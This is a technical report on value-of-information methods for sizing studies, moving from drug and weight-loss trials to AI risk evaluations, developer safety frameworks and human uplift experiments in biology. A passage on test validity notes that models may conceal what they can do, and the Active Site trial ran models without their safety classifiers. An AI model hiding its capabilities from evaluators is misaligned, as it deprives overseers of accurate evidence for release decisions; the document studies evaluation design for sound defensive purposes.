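No study that informs only θ₁ can have an EVSI higher than the EVPPI of θ₁. The regression method also gives EVPPI if the analyst uses the simulated values of θ₁ in place of the data summary. Analysts can therefore calculate EVSI with software written for EVPPI by entering the data summaries as though they were unknowns. Kunst and colleagues recommend doing this with SAVI, a free online tool from the University of Sheffield.

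Suppose the company's uncertainty has two independent sources: the savings from the new process, with a standard deviation of $3.87 million, and the cost of installing it, with a standard deviation of $1 million. Together they give the original standard deviation of $4 million. The EVPPI is $747,000 for the savings but only $8,500 for the installation cost, so the company should not pay $20,000 for a survey of installation costs, however precise. The two EVPPIs add up to less than the EVPI of $791,000 because in some cases the company would change its decision only if it learned both the savings and the installation cost.

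EVPPI can give a different answer from the more common sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies one input to see how much the result changes. Jackson and colleagues model a policy that halves air pollution from transport and estimate that it would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year. Suppose a city would adopt the policy if it prevented at least 50 strokes a year. The estimate is very uncertain, but almost every plausible value leads to the same decision, so more research would be worth little to the city. Jackson and colleagues also group the unknowns that describe how pollution affects stroke risk, because any study of that relationship would inform them all.

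The best outcome to measure can depend on how long the study lasts. Vervaart, Aas and colleagues (2023) simulated a trial of a hypothetical cancer drug, with 100 patients in each group, in *General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data for Expected Value of Sample Information*. They compared measuring survival alone with measuring both survival and the time until the disease progressed. They valued a quality-adjusted life year at 80,000.

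| Follow-up | EVSI per patient, survival only | EVSI per patient, survival and progression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,711 | 3,387 |
| 10 years | 11,311 | 11,547 |

Measuring progression adds 25% to the value of a one-year trial but only 2% to that of a ten-year trial. The calculation treats progression and survival as independent. If early progression helps predict death, the table probably understates the value of measuring it in a short trial.

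### How many arms and how long to follow up

Adding an arm to a trial lets the decision-maker consider another option but leaves fewer participants for each arm. Suppose the company has two new processes, each with the same prior as before, and can adopt only one. With 100 observations, testing one process is worth $399,000 and giving 50 observations to each is worth $467,000. With 40 observations, testing one is worth $201,000 and giving 20 to each is worth $169,000. The second arm is worth adding only if the study is large enough to test both processes reasonably well.

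Longer follow-up has a similar drawback, because patients must wait for the answer. This problem often arises with cancer drugs. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (Vervaart, 2024) reports that NICE appraised 229 cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022. In 158 of those appraisals, fewer than half the trial participants had died, so analysts had to extrapolate the survival curves.

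Vervaart applied the regression method to one of these appraisals, which assessed pembrolizumab combined with axitinib for advanced kidney cancer. Only 156 of the 861 trial participants had died when NICE considered the treatment. He simulated 5,000 possible continuations of the trial for several lengths of follow-up. He summarised each by the number of deaths and the patients' total observation time, which avoids fitting a new survival curve to every dataset.

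He assumed 277 new patients a month, a decision that would stay relevant for 90 months, and a cost of £100,000 for NICE to reconsider the drug. The manufacturer was already paying for the trial. The best policy was to approve the drug and reconsider it after another 18 months of follow-up, although the trial was due to continue for about 31 months. Longer follow-up makes the data more informative but leaves fewer of the 90 months in which to use them.

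Reducing the number of patients by 20% lowered the net gain but did not change the best length of follow-up, as in the pharmacist trials, where delay was also the main cost.

Other assumptions changed which policy was best. If withdrawing approval took six months longer than in the main case, it was better to withhold approval until the data were available. This fits the general point in *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* that new data are worth less after approval than before it when reversing an approval is costly. With a 50% price cut, the drug was worth approving even if NICE could never withdraw it. Vervaart's main case assumes a price that makes the drug only just worth its cost. That is a common pricing strategy, but it makes the expected values of approving and rejecting the drug nearly equal, which is when research is most valuable.

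The trial team can decide how long to follow patients while the trial is under way. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* proposes recalculating the net gain from continuing each time the team analyses the data. This gain is the net benefit for patients treated before the next analysis, plus the expected net benefit of the better-informed decision afterwards, minus both the value of deciding at once and the cost of continuing. The first term depends on which treatments doctors use in the meantime, so it includes what patients lose by waiting.

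### Twenty-four designs for one trial

Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, used the regression method to compare 24 designs for a trial of SWiM, an online self-help programme that helps people keep weight off after they have recently completed a weight-loss programme. It is supported by non-specialist guides and costs £221 per person. In a small feasibility study, people who used SWiM weighed a statistically adjusted 3.86 kg less than the control group after six months, but the 95% interval ran from 7.83 kg less to 0.11 kg more.

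The feasibility study gave no evidence beyond six months, so Breeze and colleagues asked four experts how large they thought the effect would be after one and two years. The resulting prior has an average effect of about 1.95 kg at one year and 1.6 kg at two. The researchers assumed the effect then fades to nothing by the eighth year. They simulated diabetes, heart disease and other complications in a population of 50,000 people, and ran the simulation 3,000 times with different values for the unknowns. At a threshold of £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, SWiM looked worthwhile for every group, with a probability between 65% and 80%.

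The designs combined two sample sizes, two lengths of follow-up and six groups of participants. Each trial would measure weight and blood sugar and would lose 30% of its participants. The trials would cost between £1.5 million and £2.6 million. Breeze and colleagues calculated the EVSI per person with SAVI and scaled it up to everyone affected over ten years. The table shows the resulting ENGS in £ million.

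| Participants recently completed | People affected per year | 1 year, 500 people | 1 year, 2,000 people | 2 years, 500 people | 2 years, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five programmes | 89,742 | 7.95 | 10.56 | 11.37 | **13.24** |
| Diabetes prevention | 53,000 | 8.57 | 9.53 | 10.10 | 10.84 |
| Behavioural weight management | 18,323 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Digital weight management | 14,268 | −0.70 | −0.64 | −0.60 | −0.83 |
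| Specialist weight management | 5,446 | −1.17 | −1.46 | −1.41 | −1.81 |
| Diabetes remission | 960 | −1.45 | −1.88 | −1.87 | −2.40 |

The best design recruits 2,000 people from all five programmes and follows them for two years. Breeze and colleagues write that most of the designs lose money, but by their own figures exactly half do. They also write that about 15,000 people a year would need to use SWiM to justify a trial.

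The number of people affected explains most of the ranking. The large two-year trial is worth £20.15 per person in the diabetes remission group, almost the same as in the combined group, but the remission programme has fewer than 1,000 people a year. The value per person is highest in the diabetes prevention group, at £29.39. SWiM has the smallest expected net benefit there, so a trial is more likely to change the decision.

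The best design is the largest, longest and broadest that Breeze and colleagues tried, so an even larger trial might be better. If the remaining loss falls in proportion to 1/n, a rough calculation from the two sample sizes for the combined group puts the best two-year trial at about 2,100 participants, close to the size they chose. There is no similar check for follow-up beyond two years.

The table is less useful for deciding whom the trial should recruit. Breeze and colleagues assumed that SWiM has the same effect on weight whichever programme a person has completed, so a trial in the digital programme would also inform the decision for people in the other four. But the researchers counted only its value to the digital group. The negative figures therefore show that a trial is not worth running to benefit a small group alone, even though recruiting from that group could still produce good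 evidence.

The calculation also leaves out what patients lose during the trial. It counts ten full years of benefit, although the first people would finish their weight-loss programmes before the results came in. Excluding the follow-up years reduces the net gain of the best design from £13.2 million to about £9.6 million, and reduces the gains for the behavioural group almost to zero.

If the health service would otherwise offer SWiM now, withholding it during the trial would cost far more. The expected net benefit is £295 per person, so a year's delay for 89,742 people would lose about £26 million. The case for the trial therefore depends on either people being able to use SWiM while it runs or the health service not offering SWiM without it.

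### Whom to recruit on a small budget

Li and colleagues found that when a significance test determines whether a larger trial follows a pilot, the best pilot on a very small budget recruits from a single group rather than from every group.

This is because a small pilot's main problem is noise. Its test statistic is roughly √n times the average effect among the participants. If two groups cost the same to recruit, mixing them leaves n unchanged and gives an average effect between the two, so a mixture is never better than recruiting only the group with the larger effect. If a group costs c per participant, a budget of b pays for b/c participants, so the statistic is proportional to the group's average effect divided by √c. A large pilot has little noise, so a representative sample is best.

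Li and colleagues derive an index for choosing the group. For a normal prior and a representative follow-up trial, and provided the treatment is not expected to do harm, the index is proportional to

(W × expected effect in the group + covariance with the effect in the whole population) / √c,

where W is a positive number that is the same for every group. The covariance is high when a large effect in the group usually means a large effect overall. A group that costs four times as much per participant is worth choosing only if the top line is more than twice as large.

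If the treatment works equally well in everyone, the index selects the cheapest group to study. This supports the common practice of recruiting whoever is easiest to reach, which critics of small trials often condemn. If the effects may differ but no group looks more promising and all cost the same, the index selects the group with the largest share of the population.

To see what counts as a small budget, Li and colleagues imagined a pilot for a real trial, which tested a short lesson with 6,320 American school students. The lesson taught that people can develop their intelligence. Li and colleagues divided schools into six types by achievement and by how supportive students' peers were. The expected effect ranged from 0.025 standard deviations in the least promising type to 0.10 in the most promising, with a standard deviation of 0.28 in each, based on a review of 747 education trials.

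With fewer than 323 students, the best pilot design was to recruit only from the most promising type of school. With more than 823, a representative sample did better than this single-type pilot, and above about 2,000 it was close to the best possible design. These thresholds depend on the assumptions that effects in different types of school have a correlation of 0.5, that recruitment costs are equal, and that there is no fixed cost for gaining access to another type of school. Such a fixed cost would be another reason to limit a small pilot to one type.

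## What must be specified to value an AI risk study

An analyst who values a drug trial can take most of her inputs from the health service. It has already said which treatments it is choosing between, it has a price for a year of healthy life, and it knows roughly how many patients it treats. For a study of AI risk, she usually has to specify the equivalents herself: which decision the study would inform, what the decision-maker believes beforehand, what is at stake, and how long the result will stay valid.

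### The decision

The simplest case is a developer choosing whether to release a model. The model is unsafe with probability π. Releasing an unsafe model costs D, and withholding a safe one costs W, because people lose the benefits of using it. The other two combinations cost nothing. The expected loss is then πD from releasing and (1 − π)W from withholding, and the default action is the one with the smaller loss. Knowing the truth would reduce the loss to zero, so

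EVPI = min{πD, (1 − π)W}.

With π = 0.1 and W = 1, the developer should release by default if D is below 9 and withhold if it is above. At D = 5 the EVPI is 0.5.

Developers can also delay, restrict access or add safeguards. Each option has its own expected loss, and the EVPI is the smallest of them. Suppose D = 100, so that the expected loss is 10 from releasing and 0.9 from withholding. If safeguards add a loss of 0.2 but prevent 99% of the harm, releasing with them has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, and the EVPI falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Good safeguards make studies less valuable because the developer loses less by not knowing whether the model is dangerous.

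To get from EVPI to EVSI, the analyst must know which results would change the action. The large developers publish safety frameworks that partly specify these results.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest rule. It defines critical capability levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable for further development and deployment. If it reaches a level for misuse, Google will release it externally only after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The rule is looser for alert thresholds, which warn that a model may be approaching a critical level. Crossing one leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, but the plan may be to reset the threshold, so an analyst would need a probability for each possible response.

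OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical, which the company says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* "map to specific operational commitments". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

A recent case shows why the exact decision rule matters. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. After more evaluations, it reported in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The extra evaluations had value for choosing safeguards only if a different result would have led OpenAI to use weaker ones.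 If OpenAI would have treated "cannot rule out" the same as "Critical", their value lay in informing other decisions, such as how to design the safeguards.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. A study could change the action taken at either review, and it may be worth more at one than at the other.

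Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the least specific about evaluations. It matches capability thresholds with safeguards, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say much in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, based on a report that weighs risks against benefits.

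The policy has also become less definite about delay. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. For its most capable models, it now commits to delay only when it has a significant lead over competitors or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. The same test result could therefore stop a release in one year and not in another, depending on what competitors are doing.

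Anthropic does not fix its tests in advance because predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious. This is a fair reason not to commit to a particular score, but the company could still write down, before each study, what it expects to do after each main result. If it expects to do the same thing whatever the result, the study has no value for that decision. For example, Anthropic plans to keep or strengthen its current protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons. A reassuring result on that threat would not lead it to remove them, so a new study matters to this decision only if a bad result would lead it to add more.

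### The prior

The analyst next needs a value for π, which can come from expert forecasts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask each expert for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the probability that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. When forecasters predict the result of a particular experiment, as some did for a trial of AI assistance in biology, the analyst can use their predictions as a prior for it.

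Murray and colleagues also link the forecasts to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI models. For example, they ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if its AI model could reliably solve a given problem but none harder. The experts answer for about five problems of increasing difficulty. An analyst can then interpolate between their answers to get a prior for any new model with a benchmark score, without convening another panel.

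Test results for earlier models are useful too, but they tend to understate danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by ranking dangers on a single scale and taking the highest level detected as the estimate. In their model, a test may miss a danger that is present but never detects one that is absent, so the estimate is a lower bound. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k per unit of the scale, the chance that the estimate is more than x units too low is e^(−kx). With k = 2, an invented figure, the estimate has a 14% chance of being more than one unit too low. An analyst who centred her prior on the highest danger detected so far would therefore be too optimistic.

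The prior must also cover how test results relate to real danger. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that a model that does badly on a well-run test probably poses no corresponding risk. But it adds that testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability, that models may conceal what they can do, and that the link between test scores and harm is poorly understood. Like the shared bias discussed earlier, these problems affect every question in a test, so they limit the test's value however many questions it contains.

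### The stakes

Murray and colleagues' method estimates the expected harm from an AI model's capabilities. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They estimate these quantities first without AI and then with a model of a given ability. An attack has several steps that must all work, so they multiply the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of success.

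| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 |
| Probability of success | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $12 million |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $108 million |

In this invented example, the model adds $88 million of expected harm a year. If attackers could get a similar model elsewhere, this release would add less, and D should use the smaller figure.

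Multiplying averages like this works only if the errors in the estimates are independent. Suppose the number of attempts and the probability of success with the model could each be 50% higher or 50% lower than in the table, with equal probability. If they vary independently, expected harm is still $108 million. If they are always both high or both low, it is $135 million. Murray and colleagues simulate many combinations of values instead of multiplying single estimates, but they must still assume which inputs vary together.

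The method has so far been tested mainly on cyberattacks, and there is little data on actual harm to check it against. In one check, an expert reviewer was sent twelve probabilities, three of which had been altered, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he would catch large errors, but one reviewer's agreement does not show that the other nine were accurate.

They also suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and aiming new evaluations at them. EVPPI, the expected value of learning one input exactly, is a better guide because a very uncertain input may have no effect on the decision.

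A break-even calculation avoids having to settle on a figure for D. The analyst instead asks how large D must be for the study to be worth its cost. Suppose that π = 0.1 and W = $100 million, and that a study costing $10 million gives the right answer with probability 0.9, whether or not the model is safe. If the developer would otherwise release the model, the study's value is the harm it avoids by catching an unsafe model, minus the benefits lost by flagging a safe one:

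EVSI = 0.1 × 0.9 × D − 0.9 × 0.1 × W.

If the developer would otherwise withhold, the value is the benefit of releasing a safe model, minus the harm from clearing an unsafe one:

EVSI = 0.9 × 0.9 × W − 0.1 × 0.1 × D,

or zero if that is negative. The table gives all amounts in $ million.

| D | Default action | EVPI | EVSI | EVSI minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | release | 20 | 9 | −1 |
| 500 | release | 50 | 36 | 26 |
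| 900 | tied | 90 | 72 | 62 |
| 5,000 | withhold | 90 | 31 | 21 |
| 10,000 | withhold | 90 | 0 | −10 |
| 100,000 | withhold | 90 | 0 | −10 |

The study is worth running if D is between about $211 million and $7.1 billion, so two experts who put D at $500 million and $5 billion should both support it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

### Whether catastrophic stakes justify any study

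Even when a mistake could kill millions of people, a study can cost more than it is worth, as the upper limit on D in this example shows. With W = 1 and π = 0.1, the EVPI is 0.9 whether D is 100 or 1,000. In both cases the developer should already be withholding the model, and raising D only strengthens the case for that. A study can then help only by letting the developer release a model that turns out to be safe, which is worth at most (1 − π)W regardless of D.

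When the stakes are higher, a study does have to be more accurate to be useful. At D = 100, a reassuring result from the 90% study would reduce the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 1.2%. Releasing would still lose 1.22 on average, compared with 0.99 for withholding, so the developer would ignore the result. The study would be worth something only if it missed fewer than 8.1% of unsafe models. At D = 1,000 it would have to miss fewer than 0.81%, which is hard to achieve when testing for rare failures. A large study may therefore be the only kind worth anything, but the developer should still not pay more than 0.9 for it.

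The argument from catastrophe works better when the danger is very unlikely. If π is one in ten thousand, releasing is the default until D reaches 9,999, and the EVPI grows in proportion to D up to that point. The limit on the EVPI may also be a large sum of money. If withholding a safe model would cost $10 billion, even a very expensive study could be worthwhile.

The study's value also depends on whether the developer would withhold the model without a study. Suppose D = 1,000 and the developer will release the model unless a study shows danger, perhaps because its competitors are about to release similar models. The 90% study then reduces the expected loss from 100 to 10.1, so a regulator or charity that cannot change the developer's default could reasonably value the study at 89.9. But persuading the developer to withhold the model without a study would reduce the expected loss to 0.9.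 Most of the study's apparent value comes from correcting a bad default, which a rule might do more cheaply.

Withholding a model may not prevent the harm if competitors release theirs anyway. One reason Anthropic gives for no longer committing to act alone is that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued. In the release problem, competitors' releases reduce how much of D one developer can avoid by withholding. They also make a public study more valuable than a private one, because a published result might change what several developers do.

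### How long the result stays valid

AI studies lose value quickly because new models replace the ones they tested. A human uplift experiment compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. SecureBio imagines a new generation of models appearing two months after such an experiment ends. It estimates that a sufficiently large experiment costs millions of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. Murray and colleagues base their risk estimates on benchmarks partly because uplift results apply to one model and soon become obsolete.

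To allow for this, let T be the length of time for which the result would be valid if it were available today, and t the time the study takes. The result arrives with a share (T − t)/T of that period left, so

value of the study = EVSI × (T − t)/T,

or zero if t is longer than T. The EVSI here is the value of having the result at once.

Suppose an uplift experiment takes six months and costs $2 million, and its result is worth $500,000 a month. If T is 12 months, the EVSI is $6 million when the result is available from the start. But the result arrives with only half the period left, so the experiment is worth $3 million, for a net gain of $1 million. The alternative is a benchmark that takes one month and costs $200,000, and whose result is worth half as much per month.

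| Validity period | Share left after six months | Net gain, experiment ($ million) | Net gain, benchmark ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 25% | −1.0 | 1.55 |
| 12 months | 50% | 1.0 | 2.55 |
| 18 months | 67% | 4.0 | 4.05 |
| 24 months | 75% | 7.0 | 5.55 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the study with better evidence is not always the better purchase. The experiment loses money if its result stays valid for less than ten months from today, and it is a better purchase than the benchmark only if T is more than about 18 months.

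The formula assumes that the default action continues during the study and that the developer can change it afterwards. If the developer instead holds back a model that it would have released, the analyst must also subtract the cost of delay, as in the company's example. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot take them back, so a later result has no value for that decision.

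The validity period can also depend on the result. A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay points out that if models only become more capable, a model that helps people do something dangerous will have successors that can do the same. An alarming result therefore stays relevant when the next model arrives, but a reassuring one may not. This matters most when the default is to withhold, because then all of the study's value comes from reassuring results. To keep the results of uplift experiments useful for longer, SecureBio proposes finding benchmark scores that track them, so that a cheap test could show whether a new model is likely to have a similar effect.

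Developers have their own rules for when results expire. Google repeats its full assessment if a new version of a model is meaningfully more capable in ways that could undermine the reasons for accepting its risk. It also sets alert thresholds to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. For example, if a model scores 20 points below the critical level and scores rise by 5 points a month, the result stays valid for about four months.

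Anthropic once required a fixed safety margin of this kind but dropped it in 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. At the same time, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because staff had to run frequent evaluations instead of thorough ones under the shorter interval. An ENGS calculation could directly compare these two options, smaller studies with newer results and larger studies with older results.

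### Proportionality, and whose costs count

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate serious risks, and EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) examine what proportionality means for these evaluations. Both lead authors work at the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

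They set three conditions for an evaluation. It is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, necessary if no evaluation with a smaller burden is as effective, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its informational value. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. The balance condition is weaker than maximising ENGS, since a regulator could meet it with any evaluation whose net gain is not clearly negative.

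Mougan and colleagues describe weighing information against burden as an open challenge. They doubt that a single measure can capture informational value, because one evaluation may be more realistic and another more sensitive to small changes. EVSI can combine these qualities, because each one affects how often the results would lead to a better decision. But it does so only for a stated decision, and the regulator must still make contestable judgements about π, D and W.

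One recommendation is to start with cheap tests and move to more burdensome ones if the results are worrying or unclear. For example, to test whether a model can find unknown security flaws in software, a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval, a simple test that gives the model the code containing the flaw. Because the test is easy, failing it is informative, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger. If the model passes, the regulator might require either BountyBench or CyberGym, which are more realistic and more expensive.

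The release problem shows when this approach is worthwhile. Take π = 0.1, W = 1 and D = 20, so the default is to withhold and the EVPI is 0.9. Suppose that 10% of unsafe models and 70% of safe ones get a low score on a cheap test. A low score reduces π to 0.016, which makes release the better option and leaves an EVPI of 0.31. A high score raises π to 0.25 and leaves an EVPI of 0.75. A second evaluation that costs 0.5 cannot be worth running after a low score, but it may be after a high one.

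Mougan and colleagues would continue testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk, and they link this to the EU's precautionary principle. Expected value can favour stopping sooner. If the second evaluation cost 0.8, the developer should respond to a high score on the first by withholding the model without running the second, even though a 25% chance of danger leaves much uncertainty. Withholding the model is the cautious choice in that case, and it doesn't require more evidence.

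All these calculations depend on whose losses D and W include. Suppose a developer would lose 5 through lawsuits and damage to its reputation if it released an unsafe model, and 1 in revenue if it withheld a safe one. With π = 0.1, it would release by default and pay at most 0.5 for a study. If D and W also include the public's losses, D might be 100 and W might be 2, because users also benefit from a safe model. Withholding is then the better default, and perfect information is worth 1.8. A developer that counted only its own losses would choose the wrong default and spend too little on studying the risk.

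W is easy to leave out when the subject is safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general risk standards, which cover opportunities as well as harms, with safety standards, which define risk by the probability and severity of harm. An analyst who counted only harm would set W to zero, so withholding would lose nothing and no study could be worth any money.

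Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden relative to the provider's size, so a small company might face lighter demands than a large one. ENGS counts a dollar of cost equally whoever pays it. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so size alone doesn't justify a weaker study. But if the cost would drive the company out of the market, its customers would lose a useful product, and the calculation should include that loss. The public could reasonably pay for the study when most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer.

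## Sizing human uplift experiments

In a human uplift experiment, every data point requires a person and sometimes weeks of that person's time. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such experiments. The 16 experiments they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

### The largest laboratory trial

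The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks of the kind involved in making a virus. A random 77 of them could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

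The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. Two more successes in the group with the models would have given that group the higher completion rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with the models. At those rates, a one-sided 5% test has 90% power with about 75 people in each group (arm). In a separate survey, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast 12% with the internet alone and 27% with the models. At those rates, the same test would need about 115 people per arm for 90% power, and 75 would give about 76%.

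The researchers overestimated success mainly on the two harder core tasks. They had assumed that 58.5% and 42% of the internet group would succeed at them, but only 18% and 12% did. Because a participant had to complete every core task, these shortfalls compounded. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success from using the models (an odds ratio of 2), and 73% power to detect a tripling.

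They also fitted a model to all five tasks together, which they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and the chance of completing the three core tasks by 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35).

These figures leave it unclear whether the models helped at all, but they are more informative for a decision-maker who only cares about a large effect. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, even the upper limit of 2.35 implies a rate of about 15.5% with AI, an increase of about 9 percentage points. That is somewhat reassuring for a developer who would act only on an increase of 10 points, although the 6.6% is based on five successes.

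### An illustration at the forecast rates

Suppose a developer has to decide, before the trial, whether to add safeguards to a model. The safeguards would prevent harm in proportion to uplift, the increase in novices' success rate, and are worth adding if uplift exceeds 10 percentage points. The developer's prior for uplift is normal, with a mean of 15 points, as forecast, and a standard deviation of 10. The threshold and the standard deviation are invented.

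The default action is therefore to add the safeguards. A trial can help only by showing that uplift is probably below 10 points, which would let the developer leave out the safeguards and save what they cost.

With n people per arm and the forecast success rates, the variance of the measured uplift is

(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.27 × 0.73) / n = 0.303 / n,

so the standard error is about 55/√n points. The prior carries as much information as a trial with 30 people per arm. The normal formula for EVSI, with a prior mean 5 points above the threshold, then gives the value of the trial in points of uplift.

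| People per arm | Safeguards dropped if measured uplift is below | Chance of dropping them | EVSI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 10 | −5 | 16% | 0.41 |
| 30 | 5 | 24% | 0.99 |
| 75 | 8 | 28% | 1.44 |
| 150 | 9 | 29% | 1.67 |
| Perfect information | 10 | 31% | 1.98 |

With ten people per arm, the developer would drop the safeguards only if the people without the model did better than those with it. A trial with 75 people per arm is worth almost three-quarters as much as perfect information.

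To compare this with the trial's cost, the developer needs to put a dollar value on one point of uplift. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. A trial with 75 per arm would therefore be worth running if a point is worth more than $1.9 million / 1.44, or about $1.3 million. The safeguards break even at 10 points, so this condition is met when they cost more than about $13 million. A developer with cheaper safeguards should add them without a trial.

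METR says that most of the cost was fixed but does not give the split. If $1.5 million was fixed, each participant cost about $2,700. At a value of $2 million per point, the best size is about 117 participants per arm, with an ENGS of $1.08 million, compared with $0.98 million for 75 per arm. A trial with 30 per arm would gain only $0.33 million, and one with ten per arm would lose $0.73 million. Small trials do poorly because the team must pay for the laboratory, the ethics review and the staff however few people it recruits.

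METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. If they could have done more valuable work in that time, the trial's cost should include the value of that work, which makes the fixed part of the cost even larger.

Hong and colleagues' result would have changed the decision in this example. A measured uplift of −1.4 points would lower the developer's estimate from 15 points to about 3, and dropping the safeguards would then be worth about 7 points. That conclusion would apply only to mid-2025 models used by novices like those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

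### When few people succeed

The trial also lowered the best estimate of how often novices succeed without AI, from the forecast 12% to about 6%. Suppose the developer had known this beforehand but still expected 15 points of uplift. The expected success rates would be 6% without AI and 21% with it, the measurement would be slightly less noisy, and the EVSI of a trial with 75 novices per arm would rise from 1.44 to 1.56.

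But someone who halves their estimate of the success rate without AI should probably expect less uplift too. The forecasters thought the models would multiply the success rate by 2.25. Multiplying 6% by 2.25 gives 13.5%, an uplift of 7.5 points, and the default action becomes *not* to add the safeguards. If the standard deviation also halves, to 5 points, the value of a trial falls sharply.

| People per arm | EVSI at 12% and 27% | EVSI at 6% and 13.5% |
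|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 75 | 1.44 | 0.52 |
| 150 | 1.67 | 0.69 |
| Perfect information | 1.98 | 0.99 |

A trial with 75 people per arm costs $1.9 million and now pays only if a point is worth more than about $3.6 million. The stakes have halved, and the same number of participants moves the developer's estimate less because the prior now carries as much information as 69 people per arm.

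The normal formula becomes unreliable when successes are this rare. With five people per arm, measured uplift can change only in steps of 20 points, and neither group can have fewer than zero successes. An exact calculation uses the beta-binomial distribution from the training-course example, with a separate prior for each arm. Beta priors with means of 12% and 27% and standard deviations of 5 and 8.7 points together give the same 10-point uncertainty about uplift. With these priors and five people per arm, the exact EVSI is 0.12, whereas the normal formula gives 0.18. With ten per arm, the exact EVSI is 0.38 and the normal formula gives 0.44.

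The normal formula overestimates EVSI here because the developer needs evidence of *low* uplift, and a group expected to have one or two successes can't fall far below that. At the lower success rates, the developer needs evidence of high uplift, and the formula underestimates EVSI. With five people per arm, at least three of those with the model would have to succeed. That is unlikely, but not as unlikely as a normal curve implies, so the exact EVSI is about 0.03, while the formula gives 0.015.

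Even a large trial can have too few successes for a test based on the normal approximation. With 75 people and a 6% success rate, the expected number of successes is 4.5. Hong and colleagues had registered such a test, but so few people succeeded that they replaced it with an exact test before learning who was in which group.

### Small trials before a release

Developers have usually run much smaller trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe the samples in earlier uplift studies as extremely small, giving 8 to 10 participants as an example. They also note that Anthropic tested novices before releasing Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that the uplift it found contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

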